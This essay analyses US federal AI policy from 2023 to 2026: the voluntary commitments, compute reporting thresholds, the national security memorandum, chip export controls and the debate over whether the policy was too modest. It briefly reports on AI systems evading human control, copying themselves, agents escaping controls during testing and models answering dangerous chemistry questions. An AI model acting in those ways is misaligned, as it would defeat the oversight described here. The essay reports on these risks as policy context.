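In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised at the White House to have people inside and outside their companies test new models before release, to protect the models' weights and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, which did not happen under Biden.

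According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the companies agreed to share details with a new division of the Commerce Department. That division was the AI Safety Institute, which the administration announced only in November 2023. The institute signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that writes standards and does not regulate. The institute could test a model if the developer allowed it to, but could not delay a release.

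Both measures would have made sense even if AI had stopped improving in 2023, because that year's models could already write working code and answer questions about chemistry. The measures were also cheap for the government and the companies.

The Geneva talks required even less of the White House. American and Chinese officials met for a day on 14 May 2024, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked with Buchanan on the chip rules, helped lead the American side. They issued no joint statement and agreed to nothing binding. In November Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers have good reason to affirm this even if AI remains fairly ordinary software.

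### The reporting threshold

Executive Order 14110 required AI companies to tell the government what they were building. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some powers over industry for national defence. The requirement applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order's text in the Federal Register defines as general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, public health or the economy. Its three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control.

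Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have these abilities, so the order used training compute as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

A common approximation shows which models this would catch:

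training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The result is 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. OpenAI has not published these figures for GPT-4, but outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model exceeded the threshold.

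At Epoch's growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs would grow from Llama's figure to 10²⁶ operations in about seven months, by early 2025. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used several times 10²⁶ operations by outside estimates, but Trump had revoked the order four weeks earlier. ESM3, a protein-design model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, had already passed the biological threshold. The company reported using about 10²⁴ operations to train it, ten times the threshold.

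The order's reporting duty also applied to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a model above the threshold, so a count of finished models understates its reach. A company planning a very large training run for 2025 had to report it in 2024.

Each company had to describe its current and planned training, say who owned and held the weights, and explain how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the company had to report any it had already run on biological weapons, software flaws, the manipulation of events or a model's ability to copy itself. The provision didn't require companies to run tests, so a company that hadn't tested for a danger had no results to report. Companies also didn't have to hand over the weights or wait for permission.

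Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Such a cluster would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on how precisely the chips do the arithmetic. At full speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. At a third of that speed, which is more realistic, it would take five weeks. The government could therefore learn where the next big models might come from even if a developer kept quiet.

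The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. The department published a draft in January 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office.

A reporting threshold above every existing model makes sense only if one expects the next models to be more dangerous than the current ones. One could support it without believing in AGI, because a model can be dangerous in a single field and reporting is a small burden for a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations.

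### The memorandum

The National Security Memorandum of October 2024, which the 2023 order had required, was an instruction from the president to federal agencies. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the nearly 40-page memorandum was the fullest statement of national security policy on AI up to that time.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the use of a model to automate the development of other dangerous models. The testing was "subject to private sector cooperation". By the end of 2024, the institute and its British counterpart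 had published results for one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

The memorandum assigned classified testing to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive hacking. The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, was to develop the ability to assess a frontier model's nuclear knowledge within 30 days of receiving the model. If officials found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute would inform its developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the memorandum gave it no power to enforce those recommendations.

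Much of the rest concerned faster visas for AI specialists, faster permits for data centres and better ways for agencies to buy software. A government could want all of these without expecting AGI. But the test for models that help build other models looks for signs of recursive self-improvement, and officials who thought the technology was levelling off would be unlikely to have asked for it.

### What was missing

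Biden signed no law that put duties on developers of frontier models. Every measure in the table relied on powers the executive already had, so a new president could undo most of them with a signature. Trump also used an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to attempt a single national approach.

There was no licensing system either. A company needed the government's permission to export a powerful chip to China, but not to train a model on 50,000 of them in the United States and release it to the public. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already suggested to a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models.

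The administration commissioned studies of AI's effect on jobs. The 2023 order asked the president's economists for a report on AI and the labour market, and the Labor Department for one on how well existing programmes could support people who lost work to AI. The economists' assignments in the memorandum a year later were about the supply of AI specialists and the competitive strengths of American AI companies. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, likewise turned from the implications for economic policy to the need to keep the American lead. None of these documents set up a fund, a retraining scheme or a new kind of unemployment insurance for office workers.

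No public document set out what the government would do if a company announced it had built AGI, or if a model escaped its developer's control. The memorandum has a classified annex that could contain such a plan, but the unclassified text describes the annex only as covering adversaries' use of AI and other sensitive security matters.

### What survived

Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office, which left much of the work to the Trump administration. The 90-day tasks were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration, and the deadline for testing two frontier models was 22 April.

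Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the compulsory reports. Three days later, he told officials to review everything done under it, including the memorandum. In July he replaced Biden's infrastructure order with one of his own, which kept the policy of using federal land for data centres.

#### Federal testing

A form of government testing returned in June 2026 under Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good models are at hacking. The director of the NSA then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

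This is legally weaker than Biden's reporting duty because companies can decline. When they agree, though, officials can examine the model itself, not just a company's account of its tests. The trigger is also better targeted, because it is based on a direct measure of a dangerous ability rather than an estimate from training compute. But it covers only hacking, while Biden's order also covered biological weapons and self-copying. The NSA's task in the 2024 memorandum is so similar that officials may simply have built on it.

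*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. A month later, the administration still hadn't published the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Trump's June order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Later that month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes this as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Anthropic has since released newer Fable models. The episode shows that a president can use existing law to restrict a particular model, so the lack of a licensing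 system under Biden looks more like a choice.

The AI Safety Institute still exists but has been renamed twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

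The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Its other work continues. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that the centre issued with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing. The centre also worked with the company Scale AI on a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test and found that they usually answered even when they recognised the danger. So the government still has people who can test models, but the public learns less about what they find.

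#### Chip sales

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the worldwide chip rule, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The formal repeal took another 18 months.

The older controls on China are still in place, though Trump has loosened them. He announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on sales to China at half of what the seller shipped to American customers and testing of the chips by an outside laboratory in the United States. The US government approved ten Chinese companies. It never allowed Nvidia to sell them its newer Blackwell chips, and the H200 is two generations behind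 the company's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

By November 2026, the Chinese government had become a bigger obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip than the US government. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Beijing has been restricting imports to make Chinese companies use domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

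In the same week BIS issued a rule that formally repealed Biden's worldwide framework and revived part of its purpose. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they couldn't buy by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units on the scale BIS uses for chip performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

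Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule is much narrower than Biden's system, which limited chip exports to most countries, but it reflects the same worry about chips in third countries. Biden's unfinished draft on cloud companies also addressed the rental problem by asking them to report foreign customers.

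The new rule may be open to challenge in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. It had also backed a bill in Congress to give it the power to control remote access, but issued the rule before that bill had become law.

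## If it expected such systems, why was its policy so modest?

Klein put this question to Buchanan late in the interview. He complained that talk of AGI turned vague as soon as anyone asked what to do about it, and said the administration had done very little to hold the technology back. "Everything is voluntary," he said, and the government had asked companies only to share safety data. He asked whether people weren't thinking creatively enough or whether it was too early.

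Klein exaggerated slightly, since the safety reports and the chip controls were compulsory. But the objection is a serious one. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. Senior officials expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years.
2. Anyone who expects such AI should take drastic action.
3. The officials did not take drastic action.
4. So they either did not believe the forecast or failed to act on it.

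The conclusion makes two very different charges against officials. One is that they didn't believe the forecast, in which case they shouldn't have alarmed Klein's listeners with it. The other is that they believed it but lacked the power to act, which might earn them some sympathy.

### Buchanan's answer

Buchanan stood by the forecast, though only a small group in the White House clearly shared it. His main answer was the remark about having no 14-point plan, by which he meant that people can expect a technology without knowing what to do about it.

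This answer is better than it sounds, because "drastic action" could mean several different policies. A government that feared AGI could nationalise the leading companies, ban the largest training runs, break the companies up or help them race ahead of China. It couldn't do all of these, and the wrong choice might be hard to undo. For example, in 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so for half a century a company that built a quieter aircraft would have had no right to fly it at supersonic speed over land.

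Buchanan also denied that the administration had done little. He told Klein that the chip controls were unique because they were "a robustly good thing that we could do early" to buy time. A policy is robust in this sense if it turns out well in most of the futures an official can imagine. The controls were robust because they had a military use even if AI never became decisive.

Marcus disagrees. He thinks the export controls, like the huge spending on data centres, rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is near and that large language models will lead to it. That is an exaggeration for the October 2022 rules, but it is closer to the truth for the worldwide rule of January 2025. Even the China rules cost American companies sales and gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

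The export controls also had gaps. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, told Buchanan that exports of chip-making equipment to China had doubled after the rules came in. Buchanan agreed that a tougher approach had been available. The United States could have used its own law to block equipment made abroad with American technology, as it did with chips, but it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier and adopted the 2023 measure of chip performance in 2022.

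Buchanan told ChinaTalk that if the United States built a lead over China and then wasted it, "we get zero points", with no partial credit for having built the lead. By that standard, the chip controls are not by themselves an answer to Klein's question about what the government meant to do with the time it had gained.

Buchanan pointed to institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, which were supposed to help the next team manage the technology, "whether it was us or someone else". That team would then decide how much regulation was needed as more capable systems appeared.

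### When waiting pays

An example with invented numbers shows when such a plan makes sense. Suppose an official in early 2025 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that very powerful AI will arrive by 2029. If it arrives and the government has done nothing useful, the harm will be 100 units.

The main danger is equally likely to be theft by a foreign state or a few companies gaining too much power. To guard against theft, the government should confine the best models to a few secure sites. To guard against the second danger, it should help spread the models widely, but it can't do both. A law requiring either policy costs 10 units. The right law reduces the harm to 20, and the wrong one has no effect.

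If the official waits two years, he will learn whether powerful AI is coming and which danger it brings. He can also spend 3 units now on groundwork, such as hiring experts and developing tests, which will let him put a law into effect more quickly later.

| Choice in 2025 | Cost if powerful AI arrives | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Guess, and pass one law now | 70 on average | 10 | 46 |
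| Wait, then act in time | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Wait until it is too late | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Lay groundwork, then act in time | 33 | 3 | 21 |

Waiting is far better than guessing if there is still time to act afterwards, and as bad as doing nothing if there isn't. If q is the chance that there will be time, waiting has an expected cost of

18q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 42q

This loss is smaller than the loss from guessing only when q is above one-third. Groundwork adds 3 units of loss compared with plain waiting, but if it guarantees that the law will be ready, it is the better choice whenever plain waiting has more than a 7 per cent chance of producing the law too late.

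Waiting can succeed only if there is enough time left to learn and then prepare. With four years left, an official who spends two years learning and three years preparing will be a year late. If groundwork cuts the preparation to 18 months, the official will have six months to spare.

The chip controls give some idea of how long preparation takes. Buchanan and his colleagues arrived at the White House in early 2021, and the rules appeared in October 2022, about 21 months later. Conditions were fairly good, because several of them had worked out the theory in print before they took office, the rules needed no new law, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave them what Buchanan called "a lot of rope".

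If a measure of that kind takes 21 months, the government had to start by June 2025, three months after the broadcast, to finish by March 2027, the earliest date Klein gave in the interview. To finish by the end of Trump's term, it had to start by April 2027. A law that took three years would have had to start by March 2024 to meet Klein's date, or by January 2026 to be done by the end of the term.

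Buchanan's answer therefore fits his own forecast better than it fits Klein's. Someone who expected AGI in two years had almost no time left to wait, but someone who thought it would quite likely arrive before 2029 could reasonably spend another year or two learning. Under that forecast, though, AGI could also arrive well before 2029.

The example ignores the possibility that the official who lays the groundwork in 2025 will be gone by 2027, which mattered a great deal in practice. If his successor ignores the groundwork, the expected cost is 63, slightly worse than if he had never acted. If s is the chance that the successor uses it, the expected cost is 63 − 42s. This is lower than the cost of guessing now only when s is above about 40 per cent, assuming the successor would have kept a law already in force.

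In the autumn of 2024, the polls were close and the Republican platform promised to repeal the executive order. An official who wanted lasting effects had reason to prefer an imperfect law, if he could get one, to a promising institute. Buchanan expected the next administration to keep most of the underlying policy, which may be why the risk of repeal troubled him less.

### Klein's answer to Tyler Cowen

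On 7 March, three days after the broadcast, the economist Tyler Cowen put a version of Klein's own question to him while recording *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Cowen asked what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI, and suggested laying people off as an early step.

Cowen said the government had accumulated at least 50 years of clumsy procedures and that getting rid of staff was very hard, so he thought it was better to accept some damage now and let future administrations sort it out over eight to twelve years. The image-generating company Midjourney had only eight people at its most innovative, and he saw no reason parts of the government could not also have far fewer people directing AI systems.

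Klein wasn't persuaded. He told Cowen, "I want to see the thing we are doing the firings for working first." He doubted that anyone would be running the Social Security Administration in 2027 like a billion-dollar company with three employees. He also thought the government had to decide what it wanted AI to do before it could know which workers it needed.

He used drug development as an example. If AI produced many more promising drugs, the bottleneck would move to testing. The government might then need more people to review trials, and it would certainly need to make it easier to find animals and human volunteers. Other offices could shrink. He therefore advised making it easier to hire, fire and move staff, without deciding in advance where to cut.

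Klein wanted to build the ability to respond and learn what the technology could do before making the large decisions, which is very close to what Buchanan had told him. He had complained to Buchanan about a lack of ideas, but he may have been consistent, because he offered Cowen several. His answer does show that a person can sincerely believe AGI is two or three years away and still refuse to take drastic action based on that belief.

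Mass layoffs also fail the test that Buchanan applied to chip controls, because they are sure to do harm and their benefit depends on the technology. As Klein said, they immediately break things that AI isn't about to fix. He mentioned people he knew at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who had been recovering money for scam victims, just as AI was about to make scams easier.

### Too little, too much, or for the wrong people?

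Lee shared Klein's frustration. In a response titled "Nobody knows what to do about AGI", he asked what people meant when they urged policymakers to take AGI seriously. The question is fair, since a warning is of little use to policymakers if it leads to no decision.

By 2024 there were several proposals for what to do, though. Sam Altman had suggested a licensing agency, and California's legislature had passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. People disagreed over whether such measures would help and what their downsides would be.

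Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AI to be extremely dangerous, were much harsher. One wrote, under a post that linked to the interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that the government "hasn't a clue". The commenter argued that a government that understood the situation would move at once to nationalise or ban the work, before AI companies overthrew or killed everyone. The commenter took the mild response as proof that officials had not grasped what they claimed to expect.

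The commenter was very sceptical of the companies' timelines, but thought that a reasonable person should allow at least a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2028, and that this was enough to justify decisive action. This makes the argument stronger, because it doesn't depend on Buchanan's forecast being right.

Whether 10 per cent is enough depends on how much harm is at stake. In the example above, suppose powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, and groundwork has a one-in-five chance of coming too late. The expected loss from relying on groundwork is then about 7 units, so a ban that prevented all the harm but gave up 50 units of benefits would be much worse. But a danger that could kill everyone is much worse than 100 units. If the harm is 10,000 units, the expected loss from relying on groundwork rises to about 205, and the ban becomes the better choice.

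So the commenter and Buchanan could agree on the odds and still disagree about policy. In the interview Buchanan mostly described dangers such as hacking, surveillance and a loss of military advantage, which are serious but which a country can recover from. An official worried about those dangers has no reason to ban the technology, so the fact that he doesn't ban it isn't evidence that he doubts it is coming. The calculation also assumes that a ban would work, but an American ban might have left the field to China, as officials in Washington feared.

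Another commenter argued that "the government" is too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated. On this view, weak policy does not show that nobody in government had strong beliefs. That seems right about the Biden administration, where the people most worried about AI did not control most of the decisions.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supported Trump, thought the policy was far too restrictive. Klein mentioned his criticism in the same question. In late 2024 Andreessen said Biden officials had told him in private meetings that a few large companies would build AI under close government control, and that there was no point in funding start-ups. He had argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths by delaying cures and other benefits.

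The measures the administration adopted look nothing like the plan Andreessen described. It licensed no models, and the reporting duty applied only to training runs far larger than most start-ups could afford. Some officials may have talked in private about going much further, but his account is not evidence that they did. His argument about delay is more useful, because acting too early can do real harm. Someone who thinks AI will cure diseases should put the harm from a ban at much more than 50 units.

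Marcus thinks Buchanan and Klein both left out a policy that would make sense if they were wrong about the timeline. If large language models don't lead to AGI, the United States will have bet heavily on one method, so he would hedge by funding research into others. He was disappointed that the interview hardly mentioned research when Trump was cutting it. Funding research into other methods is a robust policy in Buchanan's sense, and cheaper than most, but it wouldn't have addressed Klein's worry about the next two or three years, because such research usually takes longer to produce results.

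The AI Now Institute denies that the government did little. It calls the government, under both Biden and Trump, the AI industry's "chief enabler". It also complains that warnings about all-powerful AI have encouraged ever more aggressive export controls and reduced the debate to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down.

Some of Buchanan's remarks in office support part of this. When his host at CSIS said that large technology companies planned to spend $300 billion on data centres and energy for AI in 2025, Buchanan replied, "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?" He called it "wonderful" that private industry was taking on this kind of innovation, and he described how the White House had helped companies get permits faster. But the administration didn't serve the whole industry, since it imposed the chip controls over Nvidia's opposition.

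The institute's criticism points to an unstated assumption in Klein's argument, that drastic action must mean restraining companies. An official who mainly feared that China would build AGI first could take the forecast seriously and respond by helping American companies build faster. Work on power lines and permits is therefore as much evidence of belief in the forecast as safety rules are.

### What held the White House back

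Buchanan's answer to Klein makes the policy sound more deliberate than it probably was. The administration also had limited power and time, and its members did not fully agree.

The government's weak legal position explains much of why its policy was modest. Buchanan told CSIS that the Defense Department had paid for much of the development of nuclear weapons, space technology and the early internet. That funding helped officials understand and shape those technologies, which they were less able to do with AI. They could use old laws on exports and defence production, but a lasting licensing system would have needed Congress to act.

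Congress was unlikely to help, because Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from January 2023 and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing framework in September 2023, but it did not become law. The administration also didn't make such a law one of its main priorities. Export law might have offered another route, as the later restrictions on Anthropic's models suggest.

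There is good evidence that Biden's officials preferred not to go further anyway. At CSIS, Buchanan called the executive order a "light touch" and said with some pride that the administration had imposed no AI regulation. He believed careful standards would make the technology advance faster, and he gave the example of early railways, which had many accidents. When companies and the government agreed on safety standards, accidents fell and trains went faster. Marcus, who disliked much of the interview, thought Buchanan's points about railways were terrific.

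The railway story is a good argument for standards, but it fits a technology whose accidents are frequent and survivable. Engineers learned from each crash. If the worst danger from AI is a single unrepeatable event, there may be no series of smaller accidents to learn from. The story also shows that Buchanan did not want to hold the technology back, so when Klein complained that the government had barely done so, he was describing a policy that was working as intended.

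Other crises took up senior officials' attention in the early years. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his group pressed for chip controls while the rest of the White House was dealing with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, almost halfway through Biden's term. The election also limited the time available, because any measure that took more than a year had to start by the autumn of 2023 to be finished under Biden.

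Even measures with wide support could fail when several agencies had to agree. If a proposal needed the consent of five agencies, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, it would survive only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Buchanan called his own view of the chip controls "always maximalist", but Sullivan had to weigh them against other concerns. The final rules were milder than the ones Buchanan believed in, so their strength is a poor measure of his belief.

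He didn't regard this process as a fault. The controls cut off China, which he called the world's most populous country (India has since overtaken it), from an important technology and hurt a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought it fair that there should be "a gauntlet to run" before the United States did that.

The Commerce Department's export office also had too little money to enforce its rules well. Buchanan said the best argument against his policy, though he never heard anyone make it, was that the government couldn't carry it out. He rejects that argument, but it applies more strongly to a licensing system for frontier models, which would have needed inspectors who understood the models at least as well as the companies did.

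Biden's officials also differed over what kind of problem AI was. At the CSIS conference, an earlier speaker had said the AI Bill of Rights and the executive order seemed to come from a different administration than the National Security Memorandum. Buchanan joked that "we contain multitudes", then insisted that the same people had written the documents and that they were consistent. They may be, since a government can protect tenants from biased software and also test models for hacking skills, but officials chiefly concerned with fairness in hiring and housing had no particular reason to plan for AGI.

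In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, Alexander Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration and now runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says policymakers should resist treating AI as something that needs an entirely new policy vocabulary. Someone with this view would naturally favor guidance from existing agencies and enforcement of existing laws, so Pascal could consider the policy sensible even though Klein thought it timid.

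Of these explanations, the preference for a light touch seems to matter most for 2023 and 2024, when the administration was paying close attention to AI and still had time to attempt more. Congress explains why there was no law, but not why the White House asked companies for so little in the voluntary commitments. The election explains why so much came in the last three months. These explanations are consistent with Buchanan believing his forecast, but they suggest it influenced policy much less than the wish to stay ahead of China did.

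### What Buchanan has said since

ChinaTalk asked Buchanan in late 2025 what he would change, and he said he would have loved to do "even more, even faster". He was talking mainly about China: tighter limits on chip-making equipment, earlier limits on memory and more money for enforcement. He didn't say that the administration should have required licenses for AI models or put stricter obligations on American developers.

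Buchanan still defends the compulsory safety reports. He said one chief executive had estimated that complying with them took a single employee about one day a year. He meant this to show how light the burden was, but it also supports Klein's complaint, because a rule that requires so little work is unlikely to change much about what a frontier company builds.

Buchanan thinks the government should manage extreme risks that affect everyone but that no company has enough reason to address, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or major cyberattacks. He would be hesitant to go much further, and he opposes telling companies what political views their models should express. This view helps explain why the administration's rules for frontier models were so narrow. It does not answer Klein's questions about jobs, an issue that affects everyone but does not involve that kind of extreme event.

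Buchanan had also looked for other policies as powerful as the chip controls. Jason Matheny had asked his White House colleagues whether they could find ten more like them. They eventually introduced similar controls on biological equipment, but Buchanan thinks that a few actions matter far more than all the rest and that chips were by far the best opportunity. If he is right, the policy was modest partly because there were few good measures to take.

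Buchanan admitted that the administration had managed only "the very beginnings of gestures of an answer" to how agencies should reorganise themselves around AI. He again defended waiting, saying that the technology wasn't ready in 2023 and 2024. That argument is weakest here, because large organisations change slowly. Buchanan himself fears that the United States will repeat the mistake of Britain and France, which invented the tank in the First World War but used it less effectively than Germany in the Second.

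The government has also lost some of the people this groundwork depended on. Buchanan said that the intelligence agencies had "bled a lot of talent", including some of those who best understood AI. He named Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, who he said had lost his job because of the activist Laura Loomer. Buchanan called Nguyen one of the best civil servants he had worked with. The memorandum of October 2024 directed the NSA to develop classified tests, but the next administration didn't have to keep the experts who knew how to develop them.

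In an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in late 2025, Buchanan and Tantum Collins, a former White House colleague, warned that the American way of developing AI was reaching its limits. They called for a "grand bargain" between technology companies and the government. This would give the government a larger role than the one Buchanan had praised at CSIS a year earlier, when he was glad to leave the spending to industry.

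Pascal then hosted him at Harvard on 27 January 2026. Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* (2026) announced that they would discuss what Washington's focus on national security obscures, and whether "race" is the right way to think about competition with China. Both questions are central to Biden's policy. If the competition is not a race, the main reason for not slowing American companies down becomes much weaker.

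In May 2026, Buchanan and Dean Ball called for mandatory safety audits, which went further than anything Buchanan had proposed in public while he was in the White House. He had told Klein that a government needs understanding before it acts, and the flaws that Claude Mythos had reportedly found, which he and Ball could now cite, gave him more of it. If the audits took as long to arrange as the chip controls had, they would begin in February 2028, less than a year before Trump's term ends.
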